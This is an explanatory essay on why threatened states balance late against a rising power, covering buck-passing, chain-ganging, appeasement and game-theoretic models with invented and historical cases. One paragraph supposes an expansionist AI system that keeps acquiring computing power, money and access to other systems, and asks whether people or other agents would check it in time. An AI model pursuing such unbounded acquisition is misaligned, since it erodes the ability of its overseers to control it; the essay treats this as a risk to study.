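# Why threatened parties respond late to a rising power: underbalancing, buck-passing and appeasement

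## Balancing and the ways it falls short

In international relations, balancing means acting to check a threatening power. A state can build up its own strength by enlarging its army, expanding its arms industry or copying a rival's weapons, which scholars call internal balancing. It can also ally with others who face the same danger, which is called external balancing. Threatened states have often armed or allied late, even though many theorists treat balancing as the ordinary response to a state that grows strong enough to dominate its neighbours. Some states have stood by while the rising power dealt with their neighbours one at a time.

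### Why threatened states should resist

The best-known argument comes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave balance-of-power theory its modern form. It starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. Each state must therefore look after its own survival. If one state gains far more power than the rest, only their resistance can keep it from using that power against them. Other states can therefore be expected to arm and ally against a potential hegemon, a state on its way to dominating them all. Waltz expected lesser states to join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them, provided the coalition would be strong enough to deter an attack.

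Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, describe the two processes on which Waltz relied: selection, in which aggressive competitors punish states that ignore the pressure to balance, and socialisation, in which governments come to regard balancing as prudent. They also note that Waltz's theory concerns the system as a whole, in which balances of power form repeatedly, and gives no firm forecast of what a given state will do in a given year. A coalition that forms after three conquests fits the theory about as well as one that forms before the first, so Waltz can be right about the long run even if many states act too late to save themselves.

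Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, conclude that over the past two centuries great powers consistently armed and imitated their rivals' military advances, but typically avoided alliances. If so, counting only alliances misses much of the balancing that took place. Even so, two states that arm separately may each be too weak to hold off an enemy they could have held off together.

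Stephen Walt thought that power was at most part of what should be measured. If states simply joined the weaker side, the great coalitions of the twentieth century would not have been so large. *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) gives figures for three of them. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia held 27.9 per cent of world industrial production against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria, and after the United States joined and Russia dropped out, the coalition's share was 51.7 per cent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and Russia outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. The Cold War is even harder to explain this way, because in 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, yet many states allied with the Americans.

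Walt argues that states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful one. He says threat depends on a state's overall power, how near it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear. He tested this "balance of threat" theory on the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and found that it explained their choices better than power alone.

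The fourth component, intentions, matters most for the study of delay. Foreign observers can roughly count tanks and measure distances, but they have to infer intentions from speeches, treaties and the other state's past behavior, and an ambitious government has every reason to make that difficult. Two cabinets looking at the same army can therefore reasonably reach opposite views of the danger.

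### What a threatened state may do instead

Balancing costs money and sometimes lives, so a government that sees the danger may still prefer another course.

A threatened state may pass the buck, which means holding back from resisting a threat in the hope that another threatened party will do the resisting instead. Christensen and Snyder argue that a state may do this to avoid the burden, or because it expects to come out relatively stronger while the others are weakened by fighting. Waltz's example was the 1930s, when some British and French leaders could hope that Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other in check or fight to the finish.

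Chain-ganging is the opposite error to buck-passing. A state follows an ally into war because the ally's defeat would put its own security at risk. Waltz's example was Germany in 1914, which had to follow Austria-Hungary into war because it would have been alone in the middle of Europe without it. Both errors occur among several powers of similar strength, and Christensen and Snyder argue that which one states make depends on whether their leaders believe attacking or defending is easier.

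Bandwagoning means siding with the rising or threatening power instead of resisting it. Waltz used the term for joining the stronger coalition, but Walt narrowed it to aligning with the source of danger, which makes it a kind of giving in. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that Walt's definition leaves out states that join for gain. Mussolini did not declare war on France in 1940 mainly to be safe from Germany, and Stalin was eager to fight Japan in 1945 more for easy gains than out of fear. Schweller argued that states balance to keep what they have and usually bandwagon to get something that belongs to others.

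The objection weakens Walt's finding that states usually balance and rarely bandwagon, because he examined only states under a significant external threat and so left out opportunists who faced none. It is less of a problem for the narrower claim that threatened states mostly resist, and Schweller himself judged that Walt's theory held up fairly well against its other critics. Opportunists still matter, because each one that joins the rising power adds to the strength that threatened states must match.

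Appeasement means making concessions to a threatening power, either to satisfy it or to gain time. Iran in 1946 is a small and fairly clear case. Soviet troops remained in the north after the British and Americans had left. The prime minister, Qavam, agreed to an oil deal tied to a complete Soviet withdrawal, and in August he invited three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. By late September he had concluded that conciliation was not working. In October, on the Shah's orders, he dismissed the Tudeh ministers, and parliament later rejected the oil agreement. Walt regards the cabinet seats as probably a tactical concession, but an observer in August might well have thought the government was going over to the Soviet side.

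This difficulty arises generally, because these terms describe motives as much as actions. Schweller asks whether Stalin was bandwagoning when he signed his 1939 pact with Hitler, to divert an attack elsewhere, or passing the buck to France and Britain. He suggests that the two aims may be the same.

Underbalancing is a different sort of term because it describes a shortfall. Schweller (2004) writes in *Unanswered Threats* that states underbalance when they fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react to it, or respond in "paltry and imprudent ways". His 2006 book of the same title, as quoted in Herrington's (2012) review for E-International Relations, adds that the aggressor must be "unappeasable" and the state's own efforts must be "essential to deter or defeat it". So a small state that leaves balancing to a strong neighbour, and rightly expects it to act, has passed the buck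 without underbalancing. A government whose concession satisfied the other side has not underbalanced either.

### An invented case

Suppose Aster, Brill and Corda are neighbouring states, with armed strength measured in arbitrary units. Aster has 10 units and adds 2 a year. Brill and Corda have 6 each, and each can also add 2 a year by straining its budget. The arms they order arrive the following year. Aster will attack as soon as it is stronger than the state or states that would fight it.

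| Year | Aster | Brill and Corda allied, no new arms | Allied, both order arms from year 0 | Allied, both order arms from year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 28 | 20 |

If Brill balances internally, by arming without an ally, it stays 4 units behind Aster however long it continues. If it balances externally, by allying with Corda, it deters Aster at once, but by year 2 the alliance is too weak unless its members also arm. Brill might instead pass the buck, expecting that Corda will have to arm anyway because it has the longer frontier with Aster. This fails because Corda alone also stays 4 units behind. If Corda passes the buck too, Aster can take either of them in year 0.

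Brill might appease Aster by handing over a border province worth 1 unit. If Aster wanted only the province, the dispute is over. If Aster wanted more, the gap between the two has widened by 2 units, and the concession was worth making only if Brill used the time to arm or find an ally. Brill might instead bandwagon by siding with Aster, either from fear, so that Aster attacks Corda first, or for gain, to get some of Corda's land. Corda, with 6 units, would then face a combined 16.

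Chain-ganging requires an existing alliance. Suppose Brill's ally Corda starts a war with Aster over an island that nobody in Brill cares about. Brill still joins the war because it cannot survive alone if Corda falls.

Underbalancing can happen in several of these ways. In the simplest case, Brill and Corda sign their alliance and announce a rearmament programme, but each adds only half a unit a year when it could have added 2. They are level with Aster in year 2 and behind it in year 3. The last column of the table shows a less obvious case, in which the allies make the full effort and are stronger than Aster by year 4, but start two years late and are vulnerable to attack in year 2.

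In this example neither Brill nor Corda can hold Aster off alone, so the efforts of both are essential, as Schweller's definition requires. The definition works less well if each has 20 units. Either could then deter Aster for years without help, so neither's effort is essential provided the other acts, and if both do nothing it is hard to say which of them underbalanced. Yet this is when each has most reason to leave the job to the other. It seems better to ask whether the threatened parties together needed to make a stronger response and could have done so.

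### Judging what was too late

Calling a response late assumes a date by which it should have come, and historians choose that date with hindsight. For the 1930s, Robert Kaufman and Walt disagree much more about that date than about what the Western democracies did. Schweller's 1994 article reports Kaufman's argument that Hitler had given ample warning of where he was taking Germany, and that the democracies were therefore slow. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of September 1938, when Britain and France accepted the German annexation of part of Czechoslovakia, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939, when Germany took the rest of the Czech lands. In his view, the sluggishness "vanished once events dispelled any confusion about Hitler's ultimate aims".

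Schweller's word "unappeasable" has the same problem. Often the only way to prove that concessions will not satisfy a government is to make them and see them fail. The choice of cases also distorts the picture. Historians treat a rising power that attacked its neighbours as a threat that somebody should have stopped. They give less attention to one that grew for a decade and then settled down, and to the governments that sensibly chose not to bankrupt themselves arming against it. Someone who studies only the powers that attacked will find late responses everywhere and tend to underrate the harm done by false alarms.

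A response should be judged by what the government knew or could have found out at the time, and by what it had the means to do. People will still disagree about when a sign was clear enough, but under this standard failure alone does not show that a response came too late.

It also helps to separate failures to notice, decide and deliver within the response lag, the time from the first clear sign of a threat to a countermeasure that takes effect. In the invented case, Brill's intelligence service may have mistaken Aster's new arms works for tractor factories until year 2, which is a failure to notice. The cabinet may instead have understood the danger in year 0 but spent two years waiting for Corda to move first, which is a failure to decide. Or it may have ordered arms in year 0 from factories that needed two extra years to build them, which is a failure to deliver. All three would produce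 the same figures as the last column of the table, but they need different remedies. Better intelligence, for example, would not help a cabinet that already knows about the threat and hopes its neighbour will deal with it.

Schweller's three forms of underbalancing match these stages only loosely, because a response can be paltry due to a half-hearted decision or slow factories. He attributes underbalancing to divided states whose leaders face political constraints at home, which could in principle affect any of the stages.

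A similar problem could arise with artificial intelligence. An expansionist agent, here an AI system that keeps acquiring computing power, money or access to other systems without limit, might grow in plain view of others. These would include people and perhaps bounded agents, which are AI systems whose goals are limited in amount, scope or time, so that they gain little from ever more power. Any of them might check the growing system early, for example by cutting off its access, reporting it or refusing to work with it, but each would have to give something up to do so. If they wait, checking it may become much harder or no longer work. They might notice, decide and follow through in time, or they might pass the buck and appease as states have done. The direct evidence on AI systems is recent and thin, and most of what scholars know about such delays comes from states.

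## Why threatened parties leave the cost to others, or are dragged in together

An army that deters a common enemy protects every state the enemy might have attacked, including those that paid nothing for it. Economists call a benefit shared in this way a collective good. In the 1960s many Americans complained that the United States carried too much of the cost of NATO, the alliance of North American and European states against the Soviet Union, and some put this down to American virtue or other countries' irresponsibility. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked whether each country might be following its own interest.

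### Why the largest ally pays most

They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for arms. Big Atlantis has more to protect, so each extra unit of defence is worth more to it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each unit costs 6, and the next unit is worth 20 − x to Big Atlantis and half as much to Little Atlantis, where x is the number of units the two already have between them. Without an ally, Big Atlantis would buy 14 units, because any more would be worth less to it than they cost. Little Atlantis would buy 8. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis still wants 14. With those 14 units protecting it, Little Atlantis values another at only 3, so it buys none and Big Atlantis pays for them all.

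The alliance also ends up with too little defence. It stops at 14 units, though the two countries together would do best with 16. One more unit would cost 6 and be worth about 9 to them together, but neither will buy it because each counts only its own share of the benefit.

The split becomes less extreme once the model allows for the strain that arms spending puts on Big Atlantis. Little Atlantis may then pay something, though still less than its proportionate share. An ally is "large" in this argument if it values the defence highly, and size is only one reason it might. If two countries have equal incomes, the one more worried about the enemy pays more than its share. The state that takes the danger seriously first is therefore likely to pay more than the others.

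Big Atlantis could threaten to stop paying unless its ally contributes, but Olson and Zeckhauser doubt that such threats work. Big Atlantis would suffer more than Little Atlantis if it carried out the threat, and would gain little if the threat worked, because even a generous contribution from a small country adds little to the total. Conquering Little Atlantis would also make the enemy stronger.

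Olson and Zeckhauser checked the argument against 1964 figures for fourteen NATO members. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The United States spent 9.0 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly, and was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A single year's figures for fourteen countries are weaker evidence than the longer runs of alliance data that later scholars used. The United States also had military commitments outside NATO, which may account for some of its higher spending.

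Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the fourteen and the second-highest rate of spending, at 7.7 per cent. Olson and Zeckhauser use Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola, to illustrate a qualification. A state will pay for forces itself when they serve purposes its allies do not share. This leads them to the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may be better armed against the common enemy, because each keeps extra forces in case of a quarrel with the others.

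They also allow that unequal sharing may disappear in all-out war or a period of exceptional insecurity, when a government wants defence so badly that it does not cut back as its allies do more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States was mobilising. If they are right, free-riding should be worst while the danger still looks moderate, which is often when resistance would be easiest. Members of a coalition that ends up fighting extremely hard may therefore have shirked for years beforehand.

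### When one state could act for all

Some countermeasures are all or nothing, unlike arms spending, which a country can adjust by degrees. One state with a navy may be able to close a strait, or one neighbour to invade while the rising power is still weak. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) models this problem as a game. Each of n players decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to act at a cost c. If at least one acts, every player gets a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody acts, they all get nothing. A lone player would act, but each player in a group would prefer that somebody else did.

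Suppose the players are alike and have no way of settling who should go, so each acts with the same probability p. A player who acts gets b − c for certain. A player who holds back gets b unless all the other n − 1 players hold back too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better one:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)], and therefore (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b.

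So each player holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody acts is this raised to the power n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table gives values for a cost equal to half the benefit.

| Players | Chance that a given player acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

The last column approaches 50 per cent as the group grows. Each player's expected gain stays at b − c whatever the group's size, so a state with nine fellow victims does no better on average than one that faces the danger alone. Diekmann remarked on how poor this payoff is. He linked such failures to diffusion of responsibility, which the psychologists Darley and Latané had described in the 1960s, where each member of a group is less ready to act when others could act instead.

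The game also has better equilibria, in which everyone expects one particular player to act, so that player has to and the rest can safely stand by. The trouble arises when nobody knows who that player is, but a treaty or an acknowledged leader may settle the question. Groups in laboratories also do better than the formula predicts. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experimenters find individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but typically do not find that the group is less likely to succeed. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo found that between 15 and 36 per cent of their subjects liked to be the one who helps. Governments that answer to taxpayers are probably less free to act on this motive.

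### How hesitation becomes delay

Unlike the players in Diekmann's game, who choose only once, a government can see that nobody has acted and decide again next month. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, treated the supply of a collective good as this kind of waiting contest, which game theorists call a war of attrition. Everyone suffers until somebody takes on the burden of ending it, and everyone hopes that somebody else will.

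In the simplest version, acting costs every player the same amount c, each month without action costs every player v, and all of them know this. Suppose each player acts with probability h × dt in any short interval of length dt. A player who is ready to act can instead wait for one more interval. The wait costs v × dt. With probability (n − 1) × h × dt one of the others acts in the meantime and saves the player c. The player will leave the decision to chance only if the loss and the expected saving are equal:

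v = (n − 1) × h × c, and therefore h = v/((n − 1)c).

Bulow (2004), in lecture notes on such contests, balances the cost of staying in against the chance that a rival quits in the same way for two players. With n players, the rate at which somebody acts is n times h. The expected delay is the inverse of that rate:

expected delay = (n − 1)c/(nv).

If a player loses 12 by acting and every player loses 1 for each month of waiting, two players wait 6 months on average and ten players wait 10.8. The larger group has more players who could act, but each is so much more reluctant that the wait is longer. In the group of ten, each player expects to lose 10.8 from the delay and has a one-in-ten chance of losing another 12 by acting, so its expected loss is 12, the same as if it had acted on the first day. Together the ten expect to lose 120, when they would have lost only 12 if one of them had acted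 at once.

The cost of acting against a growing power also rises. Suppose all ten players see it rising by 5 per cent a month. Waiting for the first month then costs a player 1 for the delay and adds about 0.6 to the cost of acting later. If g is the monthly growth rate, the condition becomes v + gc = (n − 1)hc, and somebody acts at a rate of n/(n − 1) × (v/c + g). At the start this is about 15 per cent a month, compared with about 9 per cent when the cost is constant.

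So players who foresee the rising cost of acting move sooner, at least at first. As the cost climbs, the harm from waiting another month becomes small by comparison, and after about a year and a half the group is slower to act than it would have been with a constant cost. Players who see the current cost each month but miss the trend act less readily. By the end of the first year, their rate of acting has dropped to about 5 per cent a month, compared with about 11 per cent for players who see the trend. These figures assume that acting remains worthwhile. If the cost eventually exceeds everything a player stands to lose, nobody acts.

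In Bliss and Nalebuff's model, each player knows only its own cost of acting. As Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) summarise the result in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, players with higher costs choose to wait longer, so the one with the lowest cost eventually acts first. As time passes, each player learns that the others probably have high costs, because a player with a low cost would have acted already.

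This can reverse the effect of group size. A player with cost C waits until C times the combined rate at which the others are acting falls to v. If costs are spread evenly between a low value L and a high value H, the expected delay is (n − 1)/v × [H/n − (H − L)/(n + 1)]. The table keeps the average cost at 12 and the monthly loss at 1.

| Cost of acting | Expected delay, 2 players | Expected delay, 10 players |
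|---|---|---|
| 12 for everyone, and all know it | 6.0 months | 10.8 months |
| Private, spread evenly from 6 to 18 | 5.0 months | 6.4 months |
| Private, spread evenly from 0 to 24 | 4.0 months | 2.0 months |

When the burden of acting varies widely among members, a group of ten will probably include someone who can act with little sacrifice, and this outweighs the temptation to wait for others. The familiar claim that larger groups act more slowly therefore depends on their members being fairly similar.

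If the costs of acting differ and everyone knows them, there may be no delay. Suppose the danger will last 24 months and do 1 unit of damage a month to Brill and to Corda, and acting would cost Brill 12 units and Corda 8. Brill will not act after month 12, because less than 12 units of damage remain to prevent, and for the same reason Corda will not act after month 16. Between those dates Corda knows that Brill will do nothing, so it acts. Shortly before month 12, Brill foresees this and waits, so Corda has no reason to hold out then either. The same reasoning carries back to the first day, and Corda acts then. Bilodeau and Slivinski proved that if the contest has a known end and the players are otherwise alike, the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost acts immediately. Without an end date, they found equilibria in which any one of the players might be the one to act.

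Their proof relies on the demanding assumption that a cabinet knows its neighbours' costs and trusts them to reason backwards from a distant date. But it fits Olson and Zeckhauser's finding that the burden falls on the party with most at stake. It also shows how a short planning horizon can prevent action. A government that counts only the next ten months will never accept a cost of 12 to end a loss of 1 a month, however long the loss will continue.

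*Multiplayer War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Information* (Li and Zhang, 2023) allows for unequal players who do not know how much the others value the good. One player may act at once, while each of the others may wait for a time however much it values the good. A player tends to act sooner if its costs are lower, if it is less patient, or if the others already believe it values the good highly. A government that hopes to pass the buck therefore has some reason to hide its alarm, which makes it harder for its neighbours to judge the danger.

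In all these waiting games, one actor can solve the problem alone. In the invented case of Aster, Brill and Corda, neither of the threatened states could hold Aster off alone, so each would also have to worry that nobody would follow if it moved first. The games also treat waiting only as a loss to the players, but in international politics the neighbour a state was relying on may be conquered while that state waits.

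### Fast wars and slow wars

The danger of waiting depends on how quickly a neighbour could fall. Christensen and Snyder based their theory on this. Waltz had allowed for both buck-passing and chain-ganging, and they objected that a theory that fits opposite policies equally well explains neither. To predict which error states would make, they added the offence-defence balance, a variable from Robert Jervis's work on how states that try to make themselves safer can make one another less safe.

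If leaders believe that attacking is easy, they expect an ally to collapse within weeks unless help comes immediately, so they promise support in advance and join the fighting at full strength from the first day. If they believe that defending is easy, they expect the front-line state to hold without them, or at least to exhaust the attacker while they keep their full strength. Standing aside then looks safe and even advantageous. In the waiting game, the perceived monthly loss v is higher when leaders believe attacking is easy than when they believe defending is easy. If v is 4 instead of 1, the ten players in the first row of the table wait 2.7 months instead of 10.8.

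Leaders act on what they believe about the next war, and Christensen and Snyder argue that before both world wars those beliefs were almost exactly wrong. Leaders expected quick victories in 1914, but the war settled into trench fighting. By the late 1930s they expected another trench war, and many in Britain and France thought they could safely wait. Christensen and Snyder suggest that such errors arise because leaders generalise from the last major war and because armies that escape civilian control tend to favour attack. They admit, though, that some arguments about the strength of defence may have been excuses for buck-passing that leaders had already chosen.

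John Mearsheimer put more weight on geography. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) he argued that threatened great powers generally prefer buck-passing to balancing, but a common border with the aggressor makes balancing more likely. An aggressor can attack a neighbour directly, and the neighbour is well placed to strike back. A state separated from the aggressor by a sea or a buffer state can more easily leave the fighting to others.

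Two Russian cases show that borders are not the whole explanation. Stalin shared a border with Germany after September 1939 but kept passing the buck. In 1910 the Russian General Staff expected Germany to strike mainly at Russia if war came over the Balkans, yet it resisted a closer commitment to France. Within a few years it expected Germany to attack France first, and it tightened the alliance. Christensen and Snyder explain both cases by beliefs about how long France could hold out. Stalin thought France could resist for a long time, while the tsar's officers had come to fear that it would collapse.

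A state's indispensable ally may contribute too little, as Little Atlantis does, or start a fight and expect rescue. Glenn Snyder (not Christensen's co-author, Jack Snyder) described the resulting dilemma in 1984. A state fears abandonment, in which its ally deserts it or fails to help when war comes, and entrapment, in which the ally pulls it into a war over interests it does not share. A firm promise makes the ally less likely to desert but may embolden it, while a vague one may restrain it or lead it to look for a better ally. The more a state needs its ally, the more it tends to fear abandonment, and the more risk of entrapment it will accept.

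### The alliances of 1914

French policy shows this shift. In 1909 France gave Russia very weak support in a confrontation over Bosnia-Herzegovina. During the Moroccan crisis of 1911, Russia gave France equally weak support against Germany. French leaders then decided to tighten the alliance whatever it took. When Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army against Serbia in late 1912, Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would fight if Russia did. The French war minister, Alexandre Millerand, rebuked the Russian military attaché for Russia's weak response. Some French officials thought a war that began in the Balkans would be preferable, because Russia would then be certain to take part.

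Russia changed course similarly. In 1910 its officers wanted to finish mobilising before they attacked, about two weeks after the French. From about 1911 they increasingly feared that France would be routed and make a separate peace, leaving Germany free to turn east. Some Russians still wanted to stand aside until Germany had worn itself out, but in August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilised, without even waiting for the attacking units' supply trains. Germany moved two army corps from the west to meet the invasion, which may have slightly eased the pressure on France. At Tannenberg the Germans encircled and destroyed a Russian army of a hundred thousand men.

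Germany's war plan made a local war almost impossible. The elder Moltke, an earlier chief of staff, had intended to defend against France and make a limited attack on Russia. Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief, believed France would overrun those defences, so he planned to defeat France first. Any war with Russia over the Balkans would therefore begin with a German attack in the west. The plan also left few German troops facing Russia, which made Germany more dependent on the Austrian army and less able to let Austria-Hungary lose.

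Britain, by contrast, was protected by the Channel and a large fleet, and initially committed an expeditionary force of only about four divisions. Several of its leaders hoped to let France and Russia do most of the fighting, so that Britain would have the strongest army when the time came to make peace. It abandoned this approach only in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion and Russia seemed likely to drop out.

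The British case is some of the best evidence for Christensen and Snyder, because it comes from the same crisis as the others, and Britain, the hardest state to invade, made the most limited commitment. The French case is weaker evidence. By their own account, France changed its policy mainly because its leaders had come to think war with Germany was close to inevitable, though the new faith in the offensive also contributed. A government that expects war soon has reason to hold on to its allies whether it thinks the war will be fast or slow.

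### Did anyone have to follow?

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, rejects both the logic of chain-ganging theory and its main case, the First World War. He draws on research into how allies restrain one another and on more recent work on the war's origins. He concludes that chain-ganging did not cause the war's outbreak.

A central claim of Christensen and Snyder's theory is that a state cannot restrain a reckless ally by threatening to stay out of its war, because the ally's defeat would cripple the state's own security. But the ally also depends on the state. Germany may have been unable to do without Austria-Hungary, but Austria-Hungary was even less able to fight Russia without Germany. If Germany had clearly refused support before anyone mobilised, Austria-Hungary might not have gone to war, and Germany would then have had no defeat to prevent. The state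 is forced to join the war only after its ally has marched, and until then it has a good deal of influence over the ally.

Christensen and Snyder's own history contains signs of this influence. In the crisis of 1912, the Russians believed that Germany was restraining Austria-Hungary. According to the historian A. J. P. Taylor, they also tried repeatedly to make Poincaré say that France would not support them in a war for Serbia, because they wanted someone to blame for their own caution. A French refusal would evidently have given them a reason to stay out. One objection is that a threat to withhold support works only if the ally believes it, and Vienna might well have guessed that Berlin would come to its rescue in the end.

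German leaders promised Austria-Hungary their support in the first week of July 1914, about three weeks before it declared war on Serbia. It is hard to argue that Germany was dragged into war by an ally it had encouraged. Historians have long disagreed about how much of a war German leaders wanted. Christensen and Snyder maintain that even followers of Fritz Fischer, whose work put German war aims at the centre of the debate, accept that Germany stumbled into a world war it had not sought. That would make the German promise a bad gamble, but it would not show that Germany had no choice.

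Other links in the supposed chain are also weak. Russia backed Serbia, but Serbia was too small for its defeat to cripple Russia, so the theory does not explain why Russia had to act. France had promised to follow Russia, but Germany planned to attack France first in any case. Once Germany began carrying out that plan, France could hardly have stayed out by breaking its promise.

The theory better explains how the allies fought once the war had begun. Some Russian strategists had urged waiting while Germany attacked France. Russia instead sent an unprepared army into East Prussia because it feared that France would otherwise be beaten before Russia could affect the result.

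## When waiting or conceding can be the better choice

A government that resists at the first sign of danger may end up fighting a neighbour that wanted very little. The Munich agreement discredited concessions so thoroughly that few politicians will defend them. DiMuccio (1998), in *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations*, complained that journalists, politicians and even prominent scholars continued to condemn appeasement and ignored research that was less critical of it. Some of that research uses game theory to work out when a threatened state is better off giving way, at least for a time.

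### Not knowing what the riser wants

Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, modelled a declining state that does not know the aims of a rising one. The declining state would rather grant limited aims than fight, but if the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight early, before it weakens further. Standing firm earlier leaves it stronger if war comes, but raises the chance that the war was unnecessary. In equilibrium, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

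Suppose Aster demands a border province from Brill. Fighting now would cost Brill 100, and the province is worth 10. Fighting later would cost 130, because Aster is growing. A limited Aster stops once it has the province, while an expansionist one takes it and attacks later. If q is the probability that Aster is limited, conceding costs 10 for certain and another 130 with probability 1 − q. It is the cheaper choice if

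10 + (1 − q) × 130 < 100, and therefore q > 40/130, or about 31 per cent.

So Brill should concede even if it thinks Aster is twice as likely to have expansionist aims as limited ones. The table shows how this threshold changes with the losses from a later war and the value of what Brill gives up.

| Cost of fighting later | Concession costs 10 | Concession costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Concede at any probability | 12.5% |
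| 130 | 31% | 46% |
| 200 | 55% | 65% |

In the top row, Brill uses the delay to rearm, so it would lose less in a later war than in a war today. If Aster is certain to be expansionist, Brill then loses 90 in all by conceding the province and 100 by fighting now. This is appeasement to buy time, and in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* Ripsman and Levy (2008) say they believe it was the main purpose of British policy in the 1930s. It works only if Brill gains on Aster during the delay. If both arm at the same pace and Aster started ahead, Brill has given up the province and gained nothing from the delay.

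Brill may have to choose more than once. Suppose it sees a 40 per cent chance that Aster wants only the province, 20 per cent that Aster also wants a port worth 10, and 40 per cent that Aster wants everything. Brill would lose 160 in a war fought after it had given up both. If Brill concedes the province and fights when Aster asks for more, it loses 88 on average. If it also concedes the port and fights only over further demands, it loses 80. Brill should therefore give way twice, even though a demand for the port raises the chance that Aster wants everything to 67 per cent.

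If Aster does want everything, Brill loses 180, when it would have lost 100 by fighting at the start. Historians would then see a government that gave way twice to an aggressor and suffered heavy losses as a result, though it had made the best choice each time given what it knew.

These calculations assume that an expansionist soon reveals itself. But an expansionist that is still growing has good reason to take the province, behave well and wait. Suppose half of all expansionists would do this, and Brill initially put the chance that Aster's aims were limited at 40 per cent. A quiet year should then raise that estimate only to 57 per cent, while Brill becomes weaker.

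### Why a riser cannot promise restraint

Brill may have reason to fight early even if it knows exactly what Aster wants and how strong Aster will become. Under anarchy nobody can enforce a bargain, so a state that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's terms. Powell discussed shifting power at length in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) and set out this problem in general form in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

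Suppose Aster and Brill are dividing a territory that yields 100 a year. If they fight, the winner takes it all, but the war permanently destroys a fifth of its value. Aster has a 30 per cent chance of winning today and will have a 60 per cent chance next year. If they fight today, Brill can expect 70 per cent of 80, or 56 a year, and Aster can expect 24. Next year Aster could expect 48 from a war, so Brill would have to give it at least that much to avoid one, and could keep at most 52. Over a long enough future, Brill does better to fight now.

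Both would prefer a permanent division that gave Brill 60 and Aster 40, and Aster would agree to it today. But next year Aster could get 48 by fighting, so it would demand new terms. Brill foresees this and attacks, although both know the war will waste a fifth of what they are fighting over.

The speed of the change matters because, in Powell's analysis, bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by staying at peace. If war destroys a fifth of the territory's value and the states are patient, bargaining breaks down when Aster's chance of winning suddenly rises by more than 25 percentage points.

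Suppose Brill values each year's income at 95 per cent of the previous year's. Fighting now is then worth 1,120 to Brill. Waiting for the sudden jump is worth at most 1,088, even if Brill keeps the whole territory for the first year. If Aster's chance of winning instead rises by 3 points a year for ten years, and Aster takes each year what a war that year would bring it, waiting is worth about 1,154 to Brill, because Brill enjoys several good years before the terms become bad.

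Kim and Morrow also argue that when growth is predictable, a rising state should press its demands, and others should grant them, as it gains strength, so grievances should not build up until they cause a major war. Patience therefore makes more sense with a state whose slow rise everyone can foresee than with one that may overtake its neighbours in a year or two.

A rising power may also be able to limit its own future power, which is more reassuring than a promise. Fuerst argues in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* that rising states that fear preventive action can reassure others, and examines West Germany and France between 1949 and 1955. As part of the settlement that let it rearm, West Germany gave up the right to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on its soil and assigned its forces to NATO command. Such limits are more convincing if the rising power would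 need years to undo them and others could see it doing so.

Waiting can be expensive even when a strong defence is certain to deter a rising power. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower feared that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. Powell uses the letter to show that a state may prefer to fight a rival it can deter if permanent deterrence costs more than a war. The United States waited, and the Soviet Union eventually collapsed without a war between them.

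### Concessions that strengthen the riser

Giving way can itself shift the balance of power. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) modelled a rising state whose chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it already holds. If military strength changes smoothly with territory, the other state always gives way rather than fight, even though it knows that each loss will lead to the next. The riser uses what are often called salami tactics, each time demanding as much as it can without leaving its victim worse off giving way than fighting. The victim does no worse on average than if it had fought at the start, but the riser keeps everything that the two save by avoiding war.

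Some places matter far more than others. If the province contains the only mountain pass into Brill, losing it suddenly changes each side's odds of winning a war. In Fearon's model, any such jump can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on how the model treats the losses from war. If fighting permanently destroys a share of what is at stake, only a fairly large jump makes war certain, and losing a natural barrier will often not cause one that large.

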